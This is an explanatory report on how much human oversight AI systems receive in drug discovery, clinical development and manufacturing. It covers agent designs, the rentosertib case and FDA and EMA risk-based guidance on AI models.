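# Human oversight of AI in drug discovery, development and manufacturing

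## The drug pipeline and the meaning of human oversight

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine that a company may legally sell. It runs through laboratory research, animal studies, three phases of trials in people, regulatory review and manufacturing. Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) throughout this process to propose disease targets, design molecules, plan experiments, inform trials and control production. Human oversight means the ways people direct these systems, check their output and answer for the results. The term covers both a scientist who makes a decision herself after consulting a model's prediction and one who glances at a dashboard once a week.

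### One programme, from target to tablet

In this invented example, a company wants a tablet that slows scarring in chronic kidney disease. The stage costs below come from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which draws mainly on negotiated trial contracts from 2000 to 2018. They are cash costs in 2018 dollars and exclude the money lost on failed drugs. The odds from Phase I onwards come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which analyses trial records for 2014 to 2023 from the data company Citeline. It gives the share of programmes that pass each phase, and multiplying the shares for the remaining phases gives the chance of eventual approval.

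The company's biologists argue that a particular enzyme drives the scarring. This enzyme is the target, the molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on. A research committee decides whether to build a programme on it, and doesn't need agreement from anyone outside the company.

Chemists then look for a compound that blocks the enzyme and repeatedly redesign it to improve its potency, safety and behaviour in the body, a process called lead optimisation. The chemists decide which compounds to make next, and at the end a committee nominates one as the candidate. Sertkaya and colleagues do not give separate costs for choosing a target or optimising a molecule.

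Before anyone takes the tablet, toxicologists decide which safety tests it must pass, including in vivo studies (experiments in living animals). Management decides whether to seek permission for a trial, and a regulator and an ethics committee decide whether to allow it. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that this nonclinical stage costs $11.8 million per candidate, using a ratio from an older study. A drug entering the stage has an 8.5% chance of reaching the market.

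Phase I tests safety and dose. It typically involves two trials of about 50 people each and costs $7.1 million. The trial's physicians and the sponsor (the company that runs the trial) decide whether each group may receive a higher dose than the last. A drug that enters Phase I now has a 6.7% chance of approval.

In Phase II the company tests whether the tablet slows the disease, in trials that involve around 235 patients and cost $21.0 million. On entering this phase, the tablet has about a 14% chance of regulatory approval. When the results arrive, senior managers face the programme's most expensive decision gate, a point at which work may not continue until someone approves the next stage.

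Phase III tests the same question in several trials of about 630 patients each. The phase costs $89.3 million, and a drug that reaches it has about a 51% chance of success. The sponsor decides whether the results justify an application. The regulator's reviewers then decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The review costs the sponsor $2.6 million, and 92% of applications are eventually approved.

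After approval, quality staff decide whether each batch of tablets may leave the factory. In the European Union, a named professional called the Qualified Person must certify each batch. By subtraction, studies after launch account for about $41 million of Sertkaya and colleagues' average cost.

| Stage | Typical duration | Share that moves on, Sertkaya and colleagues | Share that moves on, Norstella |
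|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 31 months | 68% | no figure |
| Phase I | 28 months | 60% | 47% |
| Phase II | 34 months | 36% | 28% |
| Phase III | 38 months | 66% | 55% |
| Regulatory review | 16 months | 88% | 92% |

Drugs entering Phase I have become less likely to win approval. Chancellor (2024), of Citeline, traces the 10% benchmark to a 2014 article that put the chance of approval from Phase I at 10.4%. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives 7.9% for three years before 2023 and 6.7% for 2023, on 10,954 programmes. Norstella attributes part of the fall to biological markers that let companies stop a weak drug early, which is the purpose of a decision gate. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, also dispute the method. They object that phase-by-phase calculations have biases,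 and prefer to compare the number of drugs that entered Phase I with the number approved.

The estimated cost of developing a drug depends heavily on what is counted. Sertkaya and colleagues put it at $172.7 million in cash for one approved drug, $515.8 million with failures included, and $879.3 million after adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* gives $2,671 million for 2025, including failures, based on the total research spending of the 20 largest companies. For oversight, the early stages' share of the cost is more useful, and it shows that early decisions are more expensive than they look. Nonclinical work makes up 6.8% of the cash cost but 40.2% of the cost with failures and forgone returns included, because companies pay for it years before any revenue and mostly on drugs that never reach patients.

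AI has not yet changed these totals much. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small, emerging companies passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three-year period, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. In Phase II they did no better than their peers, and success rates across the industry did not change. The group was small, so the result could shift. But the pattern makes sense because most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, and a better-designed molecule can be safer in Phase I without the target being any more relevant to the disease.

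### Three kinds of AI

*AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (Seal, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predictive, generative and agentic systems. A predictive model takes a description of a compound and estimates a property, such as how strongly the compound blocks the kidney enzyme or how likely it is to harm the liver. A generative model produces something new, in chemistry usually a structure that fits a list of wanted properties.

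An AI agent connects a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots, to outside tools so that it can plan several steps, act, and adjust the plan to the results. Seal and colleagues sort the tools by function. In the kidney programme, perception tools would search patents and databases for similar compounds, and computation tools would run predictions, often with the same models a chemist might use directly. Action tools would operate pipetting robots or automated cell tests, and memory tools would store results from earlier rounds. One system in their paper, built by co-authors at the company Misogi Labs, takes in more than a hundred newly designed structures, searches for related compounds and extracts their measured properties. It then predicts the properties of the new structures and compiles a report with a source for each data point.

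Predictive and generative models need someone to prepare the input and interpret the output, so a person is involved even if nobody planned for oversight. If a model predicts a wrong number, a chemist may or may not believe it. An agent with action tools can use the same number to make a purchase or run an experiment before anyone has seen it, so someone has to build in a pause for human review.

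### Who decides when the system can act

The terminology for human oversight is inconsistent, partly for historical reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields that give the person different roles. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises an action, and in machine learning the person's corrections help to train the model. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds that many systems with this label would be better described as having the AI in the loop, because people make the decisions and the software advises them.

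In this report, a decision is human-led when a named person weighs the evidence, can reject the AI's output and is accountable for the result. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each output or action before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene.

Suppose the kidney programme needs twelve new compounds from a contract laboratory. In the human-led version, a chemist reads the model's ranking alongside the latest test results and her own notes on which structures will be hard to make. She takes eight of the model's suggestions, adds four of her own, and places the order. If the team learns nothing from the round, she has to explain why.

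With a human in the loop instead, an agent chooses the twelve compounds, obtains a quote and fills in the order form, but the order goes out only when the chemist clicks "approve". The arrangement is the same whether she studied the list for an hour or for four seconds.

With a human on the loop, the agent places the order itself, within a monthly budget, and the chemist receives a notice and has a day to cancel. If she is on holiday and misses the notice, the laboratory starts work without her review.

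*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers the clearest test for whether a person is in the loop or on it, which is what happens if she does nothing. She is in the loop if the process can't proceed without her, and on the loop if it continues anyway. By this test, a compulsory signature always puts her in the loop, however routine signing has become, and a one-day veto never does. The test can't distinguish a human-led order from an approved one, since both wait for the chemist. They differ in whether she weighed the evidence, and for that Baum and Laux suggest another useful test, whether she could have reached the same judgement by independent means. If she has only the agent's summary, she probably couldn't have.

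People on the loop can also intervene at different times. The chemist may cancel today's order, review a month of orders and change the agent's settings for the next month, or set a budget and a list of forbidden reagents before the agent starts. Only cancelling can stop an order the agent has already placed.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval for every irreversible action, including purchases, and closer scrutiny of actions that are costly, unfamiliar to the agent or likely to affect other people. This would rule out the on-the-loop version of the synthesis order. The rule adds little work when the order is for twelve compounds, but in a laboratory that orders hundreds a week, it could lead the chemist to approve everything. There is separate evidence on how often such reviewers catch errors.

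Baum and Laux go further, arguing that a well-prepared person monitoring a system may protect people better than one who approves its outputs without much scrutiny. They cite the EU AI Act, which requires overseers of high-risk systems to be able to detect anomalies, interpret outputs and override them, and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led them to reject it. A person who merely clicks to approve meets none of those demands. The argument is persuasive for a process that someone can stop in time, but it fails for the first dose given to a volunteer, because stopping the process is no use once the drug is in the body. A competent person has to approve that dose before it is given.

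### Objectives, approvals and accountability

People also use "oversight" for three jobs: choosing the objective, approving an action and answering for the outcome. One person can do all three, but large companies usually divide them.

The project leader chooses the objective before any loop begins. If the leader tells the agent to find the most potent blocker of the enzyme but forgets to say that the drug must be safe for patients with damaged kidneys, the programme will go wrong even if the chemist approves every order correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes the person who sets objectives and reviews overall results as the human "over the loop", and warns that someone in this position detects harm to individuals late.

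When the chemist clicks to approve an order, she is approving an action. This form of oversight is narrower than it looks, because she judges the order and seldom the reasoning that produced it.

Neither makes a person answerable for the outcome. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with an invented lender, where an employee reviews three hundred proposals a day from an AI agent and approves freezing customers' accounts. On their reading of European and Indian data protection law, the lender remains answerable, and the approvals are evidence that it designed its oversight badly. They use Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for an employee whose real function is to take the blame. They concede that no court has yet divided responsibility between a company that deploys an agent and the person who reviews its actions. Drug law has its own answerable parties, including trial sponsors and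 the Qualified Person, so the example is a warning to drug companies about job design but does not establish a legal rule for them.

### Four features of a decision

In this report, whether a person should lead a decision depends on four features: how severe the harm would be if the decision were wrong, whether anyone can reverse it, how quickly feedback arrives, and whether someone is legally answerable for it. Regulators use a related method, in which they weigh an AI model's influence on a decision against the consequences of an error.

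Severe mistakes are often irreversible, but not always. A factory that finds a contaminated batch in its own warehouse can destroy it, at great expense but without injury to anyone. The decision to release a batch is the point at which such a mistake becomes permanent, because the batch then goes to patients.

The speed of feedback deserves more attention. When the chemist orders a poor compound, a laboratory test exposes it within weeks, and both she and the model can learn from the result. A poor target may go undetected until Phase II. Sertkaya and colleagues' figures put nearly seven years between the start of nonclinical work and the end of Phase II, and the wait is not shrinking. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found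 that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. A model with a systematic fault in how it ranks targets could therefore misdirect dozens of programmes before the first clear failure.

Legal answerability shows whom lawmakers hold responsible, and a company cannot transfer that responsibility to software, but it is not evidence that a person decides better than a model. The features can also support opposite conclusions about the same decision, such as the choice of target. That choice injures nobody directly, the company can abandon it at any time, and no regulator requires a named person to sign for it. A company might therefore leave it to an AI system, and the only reason to keep a person in charge is that the result takes years to arrive.

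## How much of the pipeline AI now runs by itself

A company could already try letting an AI system choose a drug target. Prototypes can start from the name of a disease, propose a target and design a new molecule with one human approval along the way, but they work entirely on a computer. Robots can make and test some of the simpler compounds. Harder chemistry still needs people, and no trial in patients starts without human approval.

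### Inside a multi-agent system

Seal and colleagues describe several ways to connect AI agents. In a supervisor design, a controlling agent divides the task, assigns the parts to specialist agents and collects their results. In a swarm design, every agent can contact every other, which avoids a bottleneck at the controller but requires more coordination. The supervisor design is easier to oversee because all messages pass through one point, where a company can log them or hold them for review.

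*Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team* (Suzuki, Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025) describes OrchestRA, a supervisor system from the Institute of Science Tokyo. It has a controller, the Orchestrator, and three specialists for biology, chemistry and pharmacology. Each specialist is an AI agent built on a large language model, mainly GPT-4o. The researchers asked the system to find a drug for diabetes.

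1. The controller turns a short request into a full task description. It also opens a shared record, where the agents store the target, the candidate structures and any criticism of them.
2. The Biologist agent searches a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between genes, diseases, drugs and other items. This graph has about 148,000 items and 13.9 million links from 13 public databases. The agent follows chains of up to three links and can discard targets that already have a drug. GPT-4o then ranks the remainder by relevance, validity and novelty. For diabetes it put forward HNF1B, a protein that controls the activity of other genes.
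3. A person reviews the target and approves it.
4. The Chemist agent finds a pocket in the protein where a small molecule could sit, and a generative model designs candidates to fit, up to 1,000 per target. A fast program estimates how tightly each would bind, and a slower one re-examines the best. If the agent fails to produce validly written structures, the controller ends the run.
5. The Pharmacologist agent predicts how the body would absorb and break down each candidate and whether it might be toxic. It also simulates the drug's concentration in the body over time. It then approves the candidate or rejects it with reasons, such as poor metabolic stability.
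6. The controller ends the run if the candidate has passed. Otherwise it sends the criticism back to the Chemist agent for another round, until a candidate passes or the system reaches its limit on rounds.

Suzuki and colleagues describe the system as human-in-the-loop. That is accurate for target selection, because design work waited for a person to approve the target. During the design rounds, the user can add an instruction such as "improve metabolic stability", but the cycle doesn't wait for one, so the person is on the loop at that stage.

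In step 6, OrchestRA's controller decides when to stop by applying a fixed rule that anyone can read beforehand. This is a sensible alternative to letting the language model decide, as many agents do. The rule still depends on the Pharmacologist agent's verdict, which is based on predicted properties.

The agents did well on some checks against known answers. The Biologist agent ranked KRAS, a well-established driver of pancreatic cancer, among the leading targets for that disease. The Chemist agent searched 1,304 approved drugs for ones that block the cancer protein ABL1 and placed two known blockers near the top. But Suzuki and colleagues go too far in calling the target search "hallucination-free". The graph stops the agent from inventing links between genes and diseases, but GPT-4o still selects which links matter, and the graph doesn't ensure that it selects the right ones.

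The diabetes result has a more serious problem. Suzuki and colleagues consider HNF1B relevant because people with only one working copy of its gene can develop a form of diabetes, which means the disease comes from too little of the protein. Yet they conclude that their final molecule probably blocks HNF1B from attaching to DNA, though they say it might instead stabilise the complex. Blocking a protein already in short supply would be expected to make this form of diabetes worse. The agents' scores cover binding, absorption and toxicity, but not whether the molecule changes the protein's activity in the right direction. A biologist could have raised this at step 3, but there was no molecule to assess yet, so a second human review after step 5 would have been more useful.

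Nobody has made or tested the molecule, and Suzuki and colleagues rightly present it as a hypothesis. It scored better than randomly modified compounds on drug-likeness and predicted absorption, but the system was already using calculated properties of this kind to choose between candidates. Laboratory binding tests are a stricter check. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* (Ventura, 2026) describes a program called EvoBind2 that designs peptides, short chains of amino acids, to attach to a chosen protein. Only some of its designs bound detectably in the laboratory, despite favourable computer rankings.

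### The prompt-to-drug proposal

*From Prompt to Drug* (Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi, 2026) proposes extending this kind of system to all of preclinical research. A scientist would type a request such as "Design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis", a disease that progressively scars the lungs. A controlling model would write the research plan and create teams of agents. Biology agents would run automated laboratories to find and test targets, and chemistry agents would design molecules and have them made. Other agents would predict which patients and trial designs offered the best chance of success. Humanoid robots would operate equipment built for human hands. The system would deliver a tested candidate with plans for its clinical trials and for monitoring after approval.

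Zhavoronkov and colleagues work for Insilico Medicine, which develops AI systems for drug discovery, and the drug company Eli Lilly. Insilico Medicine (2026) lists Lilly among its commercial partners. Both companies stand to gain if the industry adopts this approach, so what the authors concede about current limits deserves more weight than what they forecast. They claim that the foundational components are already operational. They also write that AI agents have reached only the lowest level of autonomous biomedical research, in which people define the tasks and methods in advance, and that programs that predict trial outcomes still lack external validation for guiding the design of real trials.

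The authors want to minimise human interaction with the system because they say people introduce errors, bias and delay. But they also accept that accountability, safety assurance and legal responsibility cannot pass to an AI system. They ask for records of the software, data and reasoning behind each output, and want people to be able to evaluate, pause, modify or veto the system's decisions, especially where patients could be affected.

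These positions are compatible for much of the work. A chemist who no longer has to copy structures from a design program into an ordering system can keep her authority over what the company orders. The paper also calls for human checkpoints at high-stakes steps involving patients or regulators, where the system would have to wait for someone's decision.

They are harder to reconcile earlier in the pipeline. Zhavoronkov and colleagues report that in their own projects, AI tools proposed molecules nobody could feasibly make, and experts had to filter them out. People caught those mistakes long before any patient was involved because they were doing the chemistry. If people join only at the patient-facing checkpoint, they will see a finished candidate and evidence from the same system that designed it. They could veto the candidate but would have little independent basis for doing so. The choice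 of target, which comes earlier still, would get even less scrutiny.

The authors also ask for the veto "at least in near-term implementations", until AI systems become better at correcting themselves, but they put no time limit on human accountability. If a company later removed the veto, its staff would be in the moral crumple zone, answerable for decisions they could no longer stop. The proposal is consistent only if people keep the power to intervene for as long as they are accountable.

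### Rentosertib

Insilico's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, rentosertib, is the best available test of how much AI can contribute to a real medicine. The company calls it the first drug candidate discovered and developed using generative AI. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the early work in enough detail to distinguish what the software did from what the scientists did. Many of those scientists worked for Insilico.

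The scientists chose the disease and gave Insilico's target-finding program, PandaOmics, molecular data from patients' tissue. The program combined the data with information from publications, grants and clinical trials, and scored genes by several methods. Ren and colleagues had validated the program by training it on data from before a certain date and testing whether it could predict which targets would later attract drug companies. This test measures whether the program anticipates the industry's interests, but targets that attract companies can still fail in patients.

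The team then restricted the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that chemists have long experience in blocking, and switched on filters for novelty and suitability as a small-molecule target. A kinase called TNIK ranked first among the five leading candidates. Ren and colleagues write that the algorithm selected TNIK, which is a fair description of the ranking, but the scientists had already decided what kind of target they would accept.

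Ren and colleagues claim that nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target in this disease before. Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator of the current trial, makes a broader and less credible claim in Insilico's announcement, that TNIK "had never previously been linked to fibrosis". Ren and colleagues cite earlier research connecting TNIK to several pathways that drive fibrosis, and an older TNIK blocker that had reduced a fibrosis-related change in lung cancer cells.

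People made many of the important choices about the molecule too. They chose the pocket it should occupy, the site where the enzyme binds its fuel molecule, ATP. They told the design program, Chemistry42, that the molecule should form a bond at a particular point and reach deeper into the enzyme to make it more selective. The team then made and tested some of the structures the program generated. The first compounds bound strongly but had familiar defects: liver preparations cleared them quickly, they interfered with enzymes that process other drugs, and they dissolved poorly.

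Lead optimisation fixed enough of this to produce rentosertib. Zhavoronkov and colleagues write that manual redesign sometimes improved solubility and resistance to metabolism, citing the paper on rentosertib's molecular design. So chemists were still improving the molecule by hand in the AI industry's leading example. The path from target discovery to a preclinical candidate took about 18 months.

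The drug reduced scarring in mouse and rat models of lung fibrosis, and a Phase 1 trial tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the Phase 2a trial, the first in patients. It enrolled 71 people at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Investigators randomly assigned them, in equal proportions, to placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could continue their standard medicines. The trial's main purpose was to assess safety and tolerability. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare adverse events.

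The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC, a medical journal's news service, reports a mean gain of 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 ml. The placebo group lost a mean of 20.3 ml, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. Insilico describes the trend as dose-dependent, but its headline claim is based on the 60 mg group. Quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although coughing measures improved at 60 mg.

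This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the drug works, because each group had only about 18 patients. The 60 mg group did about 119 ml better than placebo, but a rough calculation from the two published intervals puts the 95% range for that difference between about 11 ml worse and 248 ml better. The true benefit could be large or zero. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review from October 2026, still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

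On 9 September 2026 Insilico announced that the first patient in a larger, Phase III trial had received rentosertib. The company plans to enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how quickly they lose lung capacity. No regulator has approved the drug, and Xu expects approval to come three to four years after the start of Phase III if things go well. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026) reports permission for a Phase I study of an inhaled version in about 80 people.

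AI is also used at this later stage. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes using a company program, inClinico, to "predict and improve" the outcomes of the drug's trials. Zhavoronkov and colleagues consider this class of tools unproven for that purpose. Physicians are still in charge of the trial, and it has a placebo group, so it can show that the program was wrong.

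If Phase III succeeds, it will be strong evidence that an AI ranking can lead scientists to a useful target they might otherwise have missed. But it won't show what the AI could have achieved alone, because nobody ran the programme without the scientists' filters, choice of pocket or redesign of the molecule.

### What automated laboratories can do

Zhavoronkov and colleagues, writing in early 2026, describe several AI systems that, unlike OrchestRA, are connected to a physical laboratory, where results can show that the system was wrong. Synbot takes a structure from the user, plans how to make it and carries out the synthesis with robots. ChemAgents reads the literature, designs an experiment, has robots perform it and analyses the results. Both can change the robots' instructions as new data arrive, but they need detailed prompts and a goal set in advance, so a person has done much of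 the thinking before the robots start.

The language-model systems ChemCrow and Coscientist can work from a general request. Asked to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, such a system can choose a suitable compound and make it with laboratory equipment. Insilico has its own automated laboratory for preclinical work, which has produced findings on compounds meant to counter ageing. The company is also developing humanoid robots to work alongside the laboratory.

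These achievements cover a small part of what a drug company's laboratories do:

| Work | What automated systems have done | What current systems cannot yet handle |
|---|---|---|
| Making small molecules | Planned routes and completed simpler syntheses | Reactions that must yield one mirror-image form; reagents that air or moisture would spoil; very low temperatures or high pressures |
| Purifying and measuring | Analysed products during a run | Crystallisation; separating tarry or waxy intermediates; purifying or measuring material partway through production |
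| Making other medicines | Produced biological drugs in a small proof of concept | Cell therapies and large molecules with several working parts |
| Testing | Run robotic tests on cells | Three-dimensional cell cultures and miniature organ models |

These limits affect which compounds are pursued, as well as how much work people have to do. If a system can make only compounds that are easy to synthesise, it may favour them and miss the best drug. Someone has to notice when the equipment is narrowing the search. In the kidney programme, a chemist might overrule the system and spend three weeks on the difficult synthesis of a molecule they think is worth the effort.

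Laboratory results also need interpretation. Ventura describes a project in which an AI system searched about 36 million protein fragments for peptides that might act against cancer and selected just over 100 for testing. Fifteen lowered the survival of breast cancer cells, and three of those seemed to spare some non-cancerous cells. Further tests on other breast cell lines left it unclear whether the peptides were targeting tumour cells or damaging cell membranes in general. An automated laboratory whose goal was to kill cancer cells could have recorded 15 successes and continued in the same direction. Its goal would have been better if it had included tests on healthy cells from the start, and people have to decide on those tests.

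### Demonstrations and routine use

Day-to-day practice is much less automated than the prototypes. Zhavoronkov and colleagues describe what usually happens after a company finds a promising compound and wants to test similar ones. Scientists search the company's collection and suppliers' catalogues with one set of programs, then rank the results with several others. They order compounds through one system, request tests through another, and use other software to retrieve and analyse the data. One scientist often can't operate all these systems and has to ask colleagues for help. AI may well do the ranking, but people move the work from each step to the next.

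Passing work between separate programs by hand is inefficient and worth fixing, but each handover also gives someone an unplanned chance to spot a mistake. If a company connects the programs into one automated sequence, it removes those chances, and an early error can pass from agent to agent. The company would need to decide which handovers to replace with a deliberate review.

Agents that could join up these steps are new to the industry. In October 2025, Seal and colleagues wrote that the first had been in pilot use for about 12 months. They reported large time savings, with some work falling from months to hours, but many of the researchers work for companies developing such systems, and the paper includes their own case studies. Large drug companies have also begun to use agents. AstraZeneca's ChatInvent, for example, assists with molecular design.

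Predictive and generative tools are further along. Insilico says it nominated nine development candidates in 2026 by late August, a company record. In *AI Meets IPF*, the company claims an average of 13 months from project start to clinical candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. These are the company's own figures, and speed is valuable only if the candidates work. But the figures show regular use of AI across many programmes, which no published demonstration of a fully autonomous pipeline has yet shown.

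## How regulators match oversight to risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, expect companies to test and supervise an AI model more closely when a wrong output could do more harm. Neither agency limits how much of the pipeline a company may automate. Nearly everything they have published on the subject is advice. The EU AI Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight apply to only a small part of drug development.

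### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. That experience informed the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, which covers AI that supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA makes some of these decisions, such as whether to approve a drug, and companies make others under FDA rules, for example when they control a manufacturing process.

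The guidance offers no way to certify a model in general. A company has to show that the model is credible for one context of use, its specific role and scope in answering a specific question. There are seven steps:

1. The company states the question that the model will help to answer.
2. It defines the context of use, including any other evidence that will count towards the answer, such as animal studies or clinical tests.
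3. It assesses the model risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. It writes a plan for showing that the model's output is credible. The plan describes the model, the data behind it and the tests it must pass.
5. It carries out the plan, preferably after discussing it with the FDA.
6. It reports the results and explains any departure from the plan. The report may form part of a submission or stay on file for inspectors.
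7. The company or the FDA decides whether the model is adequate for that use. If it isn't, the company can bring in other evidence, test more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls or change the modelling approach. It can also revise the proposed use or give it up.

The risk rating from step 3 determines how demanding the later steps are. For some low-risk models, the FDA may request very little. For a high-risk model, it may request the architecture, the origin and handling of the data, the training settings, the known biases, and performance figures with confidence intervals. The company should test the model on data independent of its training data, for instance from a different clinical trial. It should also explain whether the test data resemble the data the model will handle in use, because a model trained on old records can perform worse on new patients.

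The FDA sets no numerical pass mark, and the company makes the first assessment of its own model's risk. Because a low rating means less work, the company has a reason to rate the risk low. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating and the test plan with its staff early, which is a reasonable safeguard, but doing so is voluntary.

Step 4 recommends that, when a human is in the loop, the company evaluate how well the person and the model perform together. If a model misses 5% of dangerous cases and the physician reviewing its output approves everything, the pair will also miss 5%. Testing the model alone would not show that the physician's review caught none of the missed cases.

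The work continues after step 7 if the model stays in use. In manufacturing, for example, the FDA expects companies to monitor performance continuously and to repeat some of the tests when the model or the process changes. Some models can adapt without human intervention, so the company also has to look for unintentional changes.

### How influence and consequence combine

Model influence is how much the AI's evidence contributes relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer could be. The company rates the two separately, and model risk rises with either one. The FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs.

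Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send the low-risk group home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. Nothing else determines who stays, and a participant sent home by mistake could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly.

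Drug B is an injection that comes in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from camera images. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, for example if a nurse can't draw the labelled amount from a vial, so the consequence of an error is high. But the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the AI's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

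The same approach could reduce the risk for Drug A. Every participant could have a blood test four hours after the dose, and a physician could send home only those whose blood test and model score both looked safe. The model's influence would fall because a safe score would not be enough on its own to send a participant home. The consequence would stay high because a participant sent home by mistake could still die. To lower the consequence, the sponsor would have to change the decision, perhaps by moving low-risk participants to a supervised room beside the hospital instead of sending them home.

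In a footnote, the FDA says companies should judge the consequence from the question alone, without considering how they use the model. This is sensible because a company could otherwise argue that its model is accurate, so serious mistakes are unlikely and the model needs little testing. But the testing is meant to establish whether the model is accurate.

The definition of influence also shows why clicking to approve a model's output is a weak safeguard. If the physician in the Drug A trial sees only the model's score and approves it, she adds no evidence of her own, so the model's influence stays high. She lowers it by examining the participant or reading a test result that the model didn't produce. Either step would also satisfy Baum and Laux's test of independent judgement.

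The rating for Drug B is more lenient than it looks, because independent evidence helps only with errors it can detect. Suppose the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000. If a faulty nozzle underfills one vial in ten, the sample will almost certainly include an underfilled vial, and staff will discover the problem even if the AI has missed it. But if only 20 underfilled vials are scattered through the batch, there is about a 90% chance that the sample will include none of them. The camera system is almost the only check for such scattered faults, and the manufacturer should test it with that in mind.

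### What the draft leaves to companies

The FDA excludes drug discovery, which covers most of the AI in the kidney programme before safety testing. It also excludes AI that makes internal operations more efficient, such as allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

Whether the draft applies depends on how a model is used, so the same model can be covered for one purpose and not for another. If the kidney programme's chemists use a toxicity model to decide which compounds to make, that is drug discovery and the draft doesn't apply. If the company later cites the same model's predictions to justify a smaller animal study, the draft does apply, and it is not enough that the chemists are satisfied with the model. The FDA's March 2026 draft on non-animal test methods uses context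 of use in the same way, as National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* explains.

For excluded uses, companies have to write their own rules on who checks the AI and how. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's client alert, recommends confirming AI results by experiment, auditing outputs and documenting what the training data contain. The firm says the common legal backstop is review by a qualified person who can independently assess the output. It also warns that a submission based on AI-generated data may not meet the FDA's existing data standards if nobody has independently validated the data. A company that keeps no records during discovery may therefore struggle to support a discovery result that it later includes in an application.

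The FDA had not published a final version of the draft by mid-November 2026. Its drug centre's web page still described it as a draft in June, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* lists it as pending. The timing is hard to predict. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner who championed AI and the agency's chief AI officer have both left. The FDA (2026) still calls a regulatory framework for AI a key priority, and now uses the term "super intelligence" under an executive order.

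FDA may issue narrower documents first. Its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) includes a planned draft on the quality of AI in drug manufacturing. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the drug centre later added a supplement on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

Even a final version of the guidance wouldn't be binding. In FDA guidance, the word "should" marks a recommendation, and companies may use another method if it satisfies the law. The manufacturer of Drug B could ignore all seven steps in the guidance, but the underlying regulations are binding, so its quality control unit would still be responsible for the finished drug.

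### The EMA's two kinds of risk

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers uses of AI from drug discovery to monitoring after approval. The EMA gives closer scrutiny to uses that affect patients' safety, which it calls "high patient risk", and to uses that substantially affect a regulator's decision, which it calls "high regulatory impact".

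These categories can separate cases that the FDA would rate alike. The Drug A model has high patient risk because its mistakes could injure a participant that same night, so it needs a physician who can step in immediately. A model that measures kidney scarring on scans in the tablet's Phase III trial would have high regulatory impact. A wrong measurement might harm none of the participants, but it could lead a regulator to approve a drug that doesn't work. This model would need statisticians and imaging specialists to check the method before the trial begins.

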